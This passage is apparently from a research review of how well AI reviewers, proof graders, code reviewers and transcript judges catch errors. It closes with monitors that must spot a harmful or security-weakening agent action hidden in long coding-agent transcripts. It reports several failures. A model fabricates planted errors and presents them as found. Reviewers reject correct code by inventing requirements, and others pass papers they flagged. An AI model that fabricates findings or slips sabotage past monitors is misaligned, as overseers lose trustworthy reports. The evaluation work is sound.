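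Even a perfect estimate of the effect of length therefore wouldn't measure how heavily voters weigh length against errors, and the markdown bias score has the same limitation. To find out, researchers would need to check the answers independently, then count how often a longer wrong answer beats a shorter right one. They could reasonably start with the mathematics prompts in LMArena's data, many of which should have checkable answers.

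## AI reviewers of whole papers, proofs and code

Many tests of AI reviewers use finished papers, proofs and programs. The researchers usually know which ones are sound, because they planted the flaws themselves or because experts graded the work. Votes on chat answers, by contrast, rarely come with a record of errors.

### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments that never took place. The model made up the data, then made plots and tables from it. The researchers gave it five sets of instructions that each stressed one way to make a paper more convincing, and a sixth that combined all five.

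Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed every paper, and the average of their overall scores decided whether it passed. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers first had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A mark of 7 passed about 32% of them, which matched the conference's acceptance rate. The researchers also used a more lenient mark of 6.67, and real papers that reached it had at least an even chance of having been accepted by human reviewers.

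| What the instructions stressed | Passed at 7 (%) | Passed at 6.67 (%) | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive results | 67.0 | 82.0 | 39.5 |
| Favorable comparisons | 32.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| Statistical detail | 53.5 | 69.7 | 31.8 |
| Polished presentation | 44.0 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| All of these | 52.0 | 69.0 | 51.7 |

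At the stricter threshold, the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions under every set of instructions. Papers with impressive results passed 67% of the time, compared with 44% for papers with polished presentation.

A reviewer that has only the text can't tell invented numbers from real ones if they are consistent, and it can reasonably prefer a paper with better results. So most of these acceptances show that AI reviewers can't confirm that an experiment took place. They are much weaker evidence that AI reviewers miss errors in the text. Human reviewers would face the same problem, though the study didn't test any. The papers with a gap in a proof are a better test of whether reviewers miss errors, since a careful reader could in principle find the gap. About 35% of them passed at the stricter threshold.

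Jiang and colleagues stress that reviewers often raised an integrity concern about a paper and then gave it a passing score. Depending on the instructions, o4-mini did this with 50–100% of the papers it had concerns about, but those percentages are based on very few papers. The published rates imply about 85 to 88 papers per set of instructions, and o4-mini raised concerns about only two to seven of them. The figures for o3 are more solid because it raised concerns about roughly 180 papers in all. It gave about a third of those a passing score.

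In those cases the reviewer detected the problem despite the text's polish or length, but gave it little weight. Similarly, GPT-4 preferred long answers even though it had pointed out their errors itself.

The researchers also gave the three models 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones and asked directly whether they were fabricated. When o3 wrote a review and checked for fabrication at the same time, it flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. When it only checked for fabrication, it flagged 98% and 84%. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 57% because it flagged more papers of both kinds. Its ability to tell them apart stayed about the same, with a d′ of about 1.0 both times.

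The paper concludes that detection barely beats chance, which is fair for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. When they only had to check for fabrication, GPT-4.1 flagged 24% of the fabricated papers and 12% of the real ones, and o4-mini flagged more real papers than fabricated ones. But the conclusion understates o3's ability to detect fabrication, which was weak but genuine.

Adding the fabrication check to the review raised the share of papers that at least one model had a concern about from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share that passed at the stricter mark, from 28% to 44%. Half of these papers were real, and the published figures don't show whether the additional passes went to real papers, so the reviewers' decisions may not have become worse.

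### Human papers and machine-written ones

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 ICLR submissions by people with papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The machine papers' results were again invented, since the models predicted them instead of running experiments. But the researchers capped these results so that no machine paper claimed a bigger improvement than its matched human paper. This removes the advantage that impressive results gave the papers in *BadScientist*.

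A revised version of the study uses three reviewers from 2026 and a pass mark of 6 out of 10.

| Reviewer | Average score, human | Average score, machine | Passed, human (%) | Passed, machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47 | 71 |

The differences in score are small, but the averages are close to the pass mark, so the pass rates differ by 9 to 24 percentage points. Length can't explain why the machine papers did better, because they were shorter than the human ones.

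People didn't seem to share the AI reviewers' preference for machine-written papers. Thirteen annotators with graduate training compared the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favored the machine paper, without knowing who had written each paper. With two judgments per pair, they preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (57%) and the machine paper in 10 (33%), a difference that could easily be chance. The choice of pairs also exaggerates the disagreement, because random variation in the AI scores is likely to have helped the machine paper most in the pairs with the largest gaps.

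Among human-written papers that human reviewers had scored equally, the same AI reviewers scored papers that exposed failures or risks of AI models 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers that proposed new methods.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues had each of 12 AI models rate 898 papers from three conferences and compared the ratings with those of the original human reviewers. The results depended heavily on the model. Most models gave higher ratings than the humans did, and Llama 3.3-70B exceeded the human ratings by the most, 1.5 to 2.4 points on a 10-point scale. GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than the humans did at both ICLR conferences, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini gave lower ratings at all three conferences.

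The researchers chose the ICLR 2025 papers so that about a quarter were rejected submissions and about half had earned one of the conference's two highest distinctions. Llama 3.3-70B rated 97% of them 8 or higher, which must include roughly nine in ten of the rejected papers. GPT-5.4 rated only 4% that high, so nearly all of the best papers fell below 8. If a conference used a fixed pass mark of 8, the number of papers it accepted would depend heavily on which model reviewed them.

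However, human ratings don't establish whether a paper is sound. A paper that an AI reviewer rates higher than people did may contain no error, and people may miss errors in papers they rate highly.

### Marks for proofs

Competition proofs are a cleaner test because experts can settle whether an argument works. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs written by three AI models for 145 competition problems and had experts mark each from 0 to 7. They compared ways of building an AI grader. The best, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and combines the marks.

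ProofGrader's marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It marked 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low, so it was not clearly lenient or harsh.

The researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had missed the experts' mark by two points or more. They call one failing "appearance-of-completeness", where a proof whose sections and lemmas follow the marking scheme can earn a high mark even though its central claim is false. In one such proof, o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and then claimed that a whole range of values always satisfied it. ProofGrader also gave too much credit to elaborate methods. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro built a sophisticated argument about paths that works only if the paths don't cross, but it never checked that they don't.

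Many of the harsh marks went to untidy proofs. AI models often try one approach, abandon it and start again. The experts marked the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the false start and sometimes gave almost no marks to a proof that ended up correct. In another case, it treated much of a proof as unjustified because one point in a diagram had the wrong label.

So ProofGrader marked some tidy wrong proofs too high and some untidy correct ones too low, as we would expect if it responds to how orderly a proof looks. The evidence is only suggestive, because Ma and colleagues don't count how often each error occurred and didn't tidy up a proof to see whether its mark rose. The marking scheme may also partly explain the errors, since a grader with a list of items to find may give credit for anything that resembles them. One possible remedy is to rewrite a proof into parts that a judge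 can check one at a time.

Without the reference solution and marking scheme, all six models they tested as graders were too generous. These figures are for a single run.

| Grader | Average error, no help | Average error, with both | Within 1 point, no help (%) | Within 1 point, with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 | 50 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 | 37 | 63 |
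| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.76 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 | 34 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 | 32 | 40 |

Some of this generosity is an effect of the test, because the experts' average mark was only about 2.4. A grader that picked marks from 0 to 7 at random would be about 1.1 points too high on average. Unaided, o3 and GPT-5 erred by no more than that. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o erred by more than twice as much, so these two graders really were lenient.

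For o3, the bigger problem was telling good proofs from bad. Without help, it gave an average of 1.7 points too many to proofs that deserved 0 to 2, but 0.8 points less than it did with help to proofs that deserved 5 to 7. The marks moved towards the middle, whereas a lower acceptance threshold would have raised them in both groups. The extra credit was also large, at 1.4 points, on problems that o3 couldn't solve well itself. On one Putnam competition problem, o3 without help called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7, but with help it found a fatal flaw and gave it 1.

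In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error was meant to reduce the score by a certain number of points. They ended up with 48 solutions, which two experts marked independently. The experts' marks were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

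The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. None of the 14 models reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. The table gives results for four models that had both the reference solution and the marking scheme, based on one attempt per solution. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

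| Grader | Agreement with experts | Typical error (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 2.28 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 2.50 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 3.37 | +1.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 3.29 | +2.24 |

Three of the four graders were too lenient. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was too harsh but agreed most with the experts. The lenient graders, although newer, were wrong by much more than Ma and colleagues' best ones. One possible reason is that a correct solution with a planted error matches the reference almost everywhere, so a grader that compares the two may give too much credit for the match.

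A grader without the reference solution and marking scheme can be too harsh rather than too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in a larger set of solutions. On samples from this set, Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning switched off, marked 1.5 points too high with the reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.4 points too low without them.

Reducing a grader's average leniency or harshness is also different from making its individual marks more accurate. The researchers built a grader that has a model argue for each possible mark and then rate how fair each argument is. With this method, Qwen3.5-27B went from 1.7 points too lenient on average to 1.0 too harsh, which is only a modest improvement, but its agreement with the experts rose from 0.33 to 0.57.

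### Correct code rejected

AI reviewers were mostly too harsh on short programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models judged, without running the code, whether each solution met the written requirement.

The researchers used three prompts. The simplest asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table compares the simplest and fullest prompts on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions.

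In each cell, the first figure is for the simplest prompt and the second for the fullest.

| Reviewer | Buggy code accepted (%) | Correct code rejected (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 → 0 | 26 → 73 | 2.6 → not defined |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 26 → 36 | 2.6 → 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 → 5.5 | 26 → 34 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 → 4.9 | 36 → 49 | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17 → 6.1 | 57 → 84 | 0.8 → 0.5 |

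Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct functions, while most accepted few of the buggy ones. The fullest prompt made all five models stricter. For Gemini, the d′ values calculated from the published rates show that the model became stricter without getting better at telling correct code from buggy code. GPT-4o accepted no buggy code with the fullest prompt, so its d′ has no finite value. But on MBPP, another of the benchmarks, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 with the simplest prompt to 451 with the fullest.

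Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic. In another 39%, it invented a requirement, misread the real one or claimed a mistake at a boundary value. Complaints about readability were rare. Models don't always give their real reasons, but these rejections look more like false alarms about content than objections to presentation.

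This is strong evidence that AI reviewers don't generally accept whatever they read. It is weaker evidence about long works, because the programs were short functions and the models are much less capable than current ones. Some of the rejections may also have been fair, if a one-line task description was ambiguous.

The task probably explains part of the contrast with papers. Jin and Chen's reviewers had to say whether a program met a requirement, and the fuller prompts asked them to describe and repair faults. A conference reviewer gives one overall score, in which novelty and significance can outweigh a doubt about the results. The model matters too. GPT-5.4 was harsh and Llama 3.3-70B lenient with the same papers and almost the same instructions. But Llama's smaller relative was the harshest reviewer of code, so leniency or harshness is not a fixed trait of a model family.

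### Models' own work

AI reviewers may be more lenient toward their own work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met that standard on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

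Presentation may not explain this. Hong also found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. A model that leaves out the main point because it didn't identify it will probably also fail to detect the omission when judging the result.

The results for proof graders are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.4 points too high, DeepSeek-R1's 0.5 points too high and o3's about right, which looks like a bias towards its own work. DeepSeek-R1 also marked its own proofs a point too high, but it marked Gemini's too high by the same amount. o3 marked its own proofs 0.4 points too low.

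### Presentation as the reason

Most of these tests can't show whether presentation caused the mistakes. GPT-5, which writes fluently by default, wrote all the papers in *BadScientist*, and the main comparison includes no fabricated papers with clumsy presentation. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in well-written solutions but not in badly written ones. Jin and Chen varied the prompt but didn't vary how the code looked.

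A small experiment in *LLM-REVAL* comes closest to a direct test. A model rewrote human papers paragraph by paragraph, with the reported results and other content meant to stay the same. AI reviewers gave higher scores as more of a paper was rewritten, and the average rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once 40% of the text had been rewritten. That increase is about as large as the machine papers' lead over the human ones, so wording could account for much of that lead, whatever the reason AI reviewers prefer it.

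The experiment shows that rewriting raises scores, but it doesn't show that rewriting hides errors, because the researchers didn't plant decisive errors in the papers or compare the score increases for sound and flawed papers. The rewrites may also have accidentally strengthened some claims, as the padded scientific sentences did.

In the comparison of 12 models, nearly all devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did. For GPT-5.4 the difference was 15 percentage points. Perhaps the models give presentation less weight than people do, but they would also criticise clarity less if they found almost any text easy to follow. The topics of their criticism don't show which explanation is right.

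A check on revised papers in *LLM-REVAL* is more worrying. An AI model revised 22 papers in response to AI reviews, and the researchers looked at the complaints that the AI reviewer no longer raised about the new versions. They set aside 56 that no rewording could have fixed, such as requests for new comparisons. Two annotators found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the other 174, or 47%. The remaining 93 complaints had disappeared although the problem was still there. Some of these would have disappeared anyway, because an AI reviewer doesn't raise the same points every time it reads a paper. A second review of the unrevised papers would have shown how many.

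## Tests of finding where the error is

Localization tests require a judge to quote the wrong sentence in a document or give the number of the first wrong step in a solution, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge found the flaw.

The task in these tests is to find the first wrong step because later ones are hard to classify. When a step relies on an earlier wrong conclusion, it is often unclear whether that step is wrong too, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues explain in *LSR-Ben* (2026).

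ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, made it standard to test whether a judge can find the first error in a solution. It has about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and experts marked the first error in each flawed one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of error-free solutions that the judge passes and the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step. A judge that passes 95% of error-free solutions but finds the first wrong step in only 20% of flawed ones scores 33%.

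*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scores about 80% on ProcessBench's grade-school problems with a single prompt and 87% with methods that check the solution piece by piece. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025, so current models probably do better. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that finding the error in a flawed solution is generally harder than recognizing a sound one.

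### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a judge reads a solution in order and has a 95% chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others. To locate a first error at step 5, it has to accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the first error is at step 40, the probability is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

The judge checks step 40 exactly as carefully as step 5, so a drop in accuracy on longer texts does not necessarily mean that length or polish has made the judge less careful.

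Its wrong answers give a better clue to the cause. The table shows what this judge would do (in percent).

| Position of the first error | Names the right step | Names an earlier, sound step | Passes over the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 77 | 19 | 4 |
| Step 40 | 13 | 86 | 1 |

When the error comes late in a text, the judge's mistakes are nearly always false alarms about an earlier part. A judge that overlooks errors in long texts would instead pass over the true error. Researchers could distinguish these two kinds of failure by reporting whether wrong answers fall before or after the true error, but they usually publish only the share of right answers.

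The false-alarm rate matters most in long texts. A judge that flags 1% of sound steps and catches 70% of errors would correctly locate 67% of errors at step 5, fewer than the first judge, but 47% of errors at step 40, many more.

A real AI judge can instead read the whole solution before it answers, compare several suspicious steps and pick the worst. Its mistakes may also cluster in difficult solutions rather than being spread evenly.

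*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides some evidence of compounding in a related setting. It tested nine models on tasks with up to 32 dependent steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fit the decline in success better than the two alternatives tested. But accuracy per step also fell within long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The models were doing tasks rather than judging them, so the result supports the calculation only by analogy.

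Compounding also makes benchmarks harder to compare. Sun and colleagues built a test like ProcessBench from 3,595 solutions in science and logic, and found that models were markedly worse at finding errors there than in mathematics. But the solutions in their test average 13.7 steps, against 7.1 in ProcessBench, so part of the gap may come from length rather than subject.

They also found that general-purpose models tended to flag too many errors, while process reward models, which developers train to score individual steps, tended to miss errors. If that pattern holds, general-purpose models should raise more false alarms on long solutions, and process reward models should miss more errors in them.

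### Planted errors in documents

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on medicine and supply chains. One was a misspelling, one reversed a claim (for example, "robust" became "fragile"), and one was an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

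| Papers per request | Papers in total | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 ("small batch") | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 ("large batch") | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, the model reported no difficulty and returned tidy tables of errors with page numbers, quotations and reasons. But many of the errors were invented, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". The model had apparently inferred what kind of error the researchers wanted and made up examples.

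Every paper in the test contained errors, so if the researchers had asked only whether each paper was flawed, they would have counted these invented reports as successes.

The collapse is weak evidence about the effect of length, though. One of the "small" batches had seven papers, and the model found 15 of its 21 errors (71%). Adding an eighth paper can hardly explain a fall to 2.8%. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address. If it never received the papers, it could only say so or make something up, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that failed downloads would produce the same result.

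The researchers also conclude that the model most often misses plausible errors. Outside the large batches, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 misspellings. These samples are too small to establish a difference between the error types, and the test used one model and one run.

Planting errors in papers makes it easy to count the ones a judge misses, but its false alarms are harder to count because the original papers may also contain errors. In one paper the model reported six errors, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether they were real. Parekh and colleagues cite Lovering and colleagues (2025), who reviewed such extra findings and judged most of them to be real errors.

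Son and colleagues (2025) tested models on 83 published papers whose errors had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of a model's findings were right.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports a larger test of planted errors. He, Gu and colleagues collected 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and had GPT-4o write 4,123 errors into them. Some errors contradict general knowledge, such as the date February 30. Others misuse financial terms or conflict with a figure elsewhere in the document. Five experts checked the results.

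To get credit, a judge had to quote the sentence containing the error and name the right type of error. F1 here combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right, with recall, the share of planted errors that it finds. ProcessBench defines F1 differently.

GPT-4o scored highest of the AI judges, with an F1 of 48%, although it may have had an advantage because it had written the errors. Its main weakness was false alarms. It found 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were right. Two finance students who checked 100 of the documents scored 64%. About 84% of their flags were right, but they missed more errors than GPT-4o did, finding only 44–61%, depending on the category.

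Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 scored 53% on a small English version of the test, but GPT-4o was not tested on that version.

Scores were much lower on long documents. The best F1 for any model was 58–60% on research reports, which were the shortest documents, 45% on tender announcements, and 10–17% on company bylaws and prospectuses, which were the longest. He and colleagues conclude that length severely harms performance.

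A judge's F1 would fall on long documents even if it found the same share of errors and raised false alarms at the same rate per word, because these documents have many more words but about the same number of errors. A typical document has about 4,500 words and four errors. At its overall rates, GPT-4o would correctly flag about three of those errors and raise four or five false alarms. Documents in the very long set average about 71,500 words. At the same rates, GPT-4o would raise more than 70 false alarms per document, and its F1 would drop to about 6%. The actual scores were higher than that, so they don't show that the judges missed more errors in long documents.

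The types of document differ in their mix of errors as well as in length. For instance, the researchers planted more contradictory clauses in contracts and more wrong calculations in research reports, and some kinds of error were much harder for models to find than others. The set of very long documents has only 24 documents and 83 errors.

Two further results bear more directly on whether length hides errors:

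- **Position.** For six of nine models, scores were lowest for errors in the middle third of a document. Qwen3-14B scored 23% at the beginning, 13% in the middle and 21% at the end. This is better evidence that errors can get lost, because all three parts belong to the same documents. But the scores were low everywhere, and three models did not show the pattern.
- **Splitting.** If length hid errors, cutting the documents into pieces should have exposed them. Averaged over five small models and settings, the best prompt for pieces found 29% of the errors and the best prompt for whole documents found 28%. Splitting may have helped with some errors and hurt with others, since a judge can't notice that two distant passages disagree if it never sees them together.

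### Errors in agent transcripts

An agent's transcript is harder to check than a solution to a mathematics problem, because a step can be reasonable and still achieve nothing. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each step one of three labels: correct and useful, neutral, or wrong or harmful. A search that finds nothing may be neutral, while inventing a search result is wrong.

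The benchmark has 1,000 transcripts of agents answering questions, doing online research, using software tools or handling customer-service requests. Annotators labeled 8,509 steps in these transcripts. When they found an error, they also marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected itself or moved on to something unrelated.

The table shows the judges that did best on either measure among the commercial models, plus a small model for comparison.

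| Judge | Steps labeled correctly (%) | First error correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

Gemini's 81.6% is close to the rate at which people agree with each other. Two experts labeled each transcript and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. A separate group that relabeled 100 transcripts agreed with the final labels on 84.1%.

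In the second column, a judge is also marked correct when it reports no error in a transcript that has none, so a judge that never flagged anything would get every error-free transcript right. This makes the measure more lenient than it looks and explains how Llama could score higher on first errors than on individual steps.

These results don't fit the simple calculation, which assumes that mistakes are independent. In the customer-service tasks, which have about 14 steps each, Gemini labeled 83.4% of steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would label all 14 steps correctly only about 8% of the time. Yet it scored 63.6% on first errors, so its mistakes must cluster. The labeling rule makes this likely, since a judge that misses one error will often mislabel all the steps that depend on it.

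On the longest quarter of the transcripts, first-error scores fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge, and step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points. Compounding could explain why first-error scores fell more, but not why step accuracy fell at all, because in the calculation the judge is equally reliable at every step.

That still doesn't prove that length was the cause. Harder tasks tend to produce longer transcripts, and in three of the four task types, failed runs were longer than successful ones. The longest transcripts probably include fewer error-free runs, where a judge can score without locating an error.

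Fan and colleagues examined two judges in detail, Gemini and a smaller Qwen model, and both labeled too many steps as correct. The judge in the calculation, by contrast, fails on late errors mainly because it flags correct steps as wrong. Fan and colleagues also describe cases where judges missed small factual errors in long messages, or invented rules and rejected sound steps, but don't report how common either problem was.

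Neither pattern shows whether presentation mattered, because the researchers didn't vary how the transcripts were written.

### The step that caused the failure

Many wrong steps do no lasting damage. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, annotated 50 failed transcripts and found 381 errors, almost eight per transcript. One error in each transcript caused the failure. The agent later repaired 62% of the other 331. Another 31% lasted until the end, and 7% had no effect on anything that followed.

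The test is to find the critical error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The accuracy of the baseline methods, which included seven leading models given a single prompt, fell from 35–50% on short transcripts to below 15% on long ones.

Some decline in accuracy on longer transcripts is inevitable when only one exact step counts as right. A random guess succeeds one time in 10 on a 10-step transcript and one time in 120 on a 120-step transcript. People find the task hard too. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark the error in each of 110 long programming transcripts, and dropped 24 because no two annotators chose the same step. Transcripts in the final set averaged about 120 steps.

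The models given a single prompt also saw transcripts that the researchers had cut to fit a length limit, so they may have failed in some cases because the relevant text was missing.

The way the team made its answer key allows a more revealing comparison. Three models first suggested the critical step, using the full transcript, the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as the failing software tests. Human annotators then saw these suggestions and made the final choice. The table shows how often each model agreed with the final answer under the two conditions.

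| Model | Customer service: transcript only (%) | Customer service: with failure details (%) | Programming: transcript only (%) | Programming: with failure details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 76.8 | 17.4 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 64.5 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 55.8 |

When given the details, GPT-5.4 did about as well on the programming transcripts as on the customer-service ones, which were a quarter as long. Much of its difficulty with the long transcripts therefore seems to have come from not knowing what had gone wrong, rather than from their length. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of having the details, because the annotators may have followed the models' suggestions and because the models in the first condition saw shortened transcripts.

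Qi and colleagues' own method, TRAJDEBUG, breaks the search into stages. A model first summarizes the transcript at three levels of detail, so that it can read the current step in full and distant steps in brief. It then looks for errors one step at a time. To report an error, it must quote both the wrong statement and whatever the statement contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result. It groups errors that contradict the same thing, then checks whether the agent later fixed them and whether they had a lasting effect. Finally, it chooses the critical error from those that still matter.

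In one example, a customer wanted to upgrade a flight booking, and the airline required every flight in a booking to be in the same cabin class. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight. Several payments then failed, and the agent attributed this to a problem with the customer's gift cards. TRAJDEBUG correctly chose step 25, although an earlier step contained an arithmetic error and later steps had more obvious failures.

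Across seven sets of transcripts, TRAJDEBUG raised one Qwen model's accuracy at locating errors from 25.7% to 34.1%. The best single-prompt result was 31.3%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. TRAJDEBUG's accuracy stayed above 20% on the longest transcripts. On the programming set, it located the error in only six more of the 86 transcripts than the same model did with a single prompt.

Naming the exact step may matter less for repairing the agent's work. When agents retried the failed tasks with feedback from TRAJDEBUG, the average success rate rose from 78% to 89%. With feedback from a simple debugging prompt, it rose to 87%.

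High scores for locating errors need checking, because a judge can sometimes score well without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step as the error. It was right 67–96% of the time in their data. In most of their failed runs, the agent had given up, and the convention was to label the error at the point where it gave up.

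Replaying the agents' actions on a fresh copy of the database showed that only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that made success impossible. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance. The paper recommends subtracting from a judge's accuracy the score of the best rule that uses only a step's position. After this correction, the methods it tested had no advantage on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

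Their data also include failures that a reader could hardly detect from the text. A failed customer-service run could end with the same polite handover to a human as a successful one. When they asked a Mistral model whether each run had failed, its confidence separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

A judge can notice an error but name the wrong step. Wang and colleagues distinguish the step that introduces an error (its origin) from the step where it becomes visible (its exposure).

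The main example is a chain of medical reasoning about a 10-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe how genes and immune cells contribute to the disease, so the argument still seems sound. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", but beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that makes patients pass more urine. A judge that checked each part only against what came before named step 5 rather than step 2 as the first error.

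A localization test marks a judge wrong for naming the wrong step, just as it would if the judge had found no error at all. But a judge that names the wrong step has still rejected the flawed reasoning. Low localization scores therefore make judges seem to accept flawed work more often than they do.

The example also shows that coherence can hide an error even when the wording isn't polished. Once a judge accepts a wrong step, later steps that follow from it look well supported. Similarly, every later result in Schwartz's physics draft depended on the wrong formula.

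Wang and colleagues' method checks whether each part of the reasoning follows from what came before and whether it properly supports what comes next. Where the two checks disagree, the model examines that passage in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five places where the inconsistency may have started, rewrites each in turn and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, the new method located at most 6 percentage points more errors than checking forwards only. The gains were larger on 450 chains of medical reasoning, half of which contained a planted error. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for forward checking and the second is for the new method.

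| Judge | First error located (%) | Sound reasoning passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 → 40 | 82 → 71 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29 → 38 | 80 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 → 42 | 59 → 49 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 12 → 27 | 88 → 87 |

With Llama as the judge, the method located more than twice as many errors and rejected almost no additional sound chains. The other three judges located 8 to 12 points more errors but also rejected 8 to 11 points more of the sound chains, so part of their gain may come from flagging more chains in general.

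The researchers also tested Llama on chains of plain additions, where prose style can hardly matter. From the smallest problems to the largest, forward checking fell from 99% to 47% and the new method from 98% to 57%.

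## Monitors reading long agent transcripts

Judges usually did worse at locating errors in longer transcripts, but longer transcripts tend to come from harder tasks. Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by taking a transcript with a known harmful action and adding harmless work around it, so that the monitor has to find the same action in much more text. This task is otherwise easier than locating the first error, because the monitor only has to determine whether the transcript contains anything harmful.

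### Harmless work around a harmful action

Martin and Roger ran this test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026). They point out that transcripts from coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000.

They built two kinds of test. For the first, they added an obviously harmful command to one of the agent's actions in harmless sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For the second, they joined harmless Claude Code sessions to transcripts from a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which an agent weakens a system's security more subtly.

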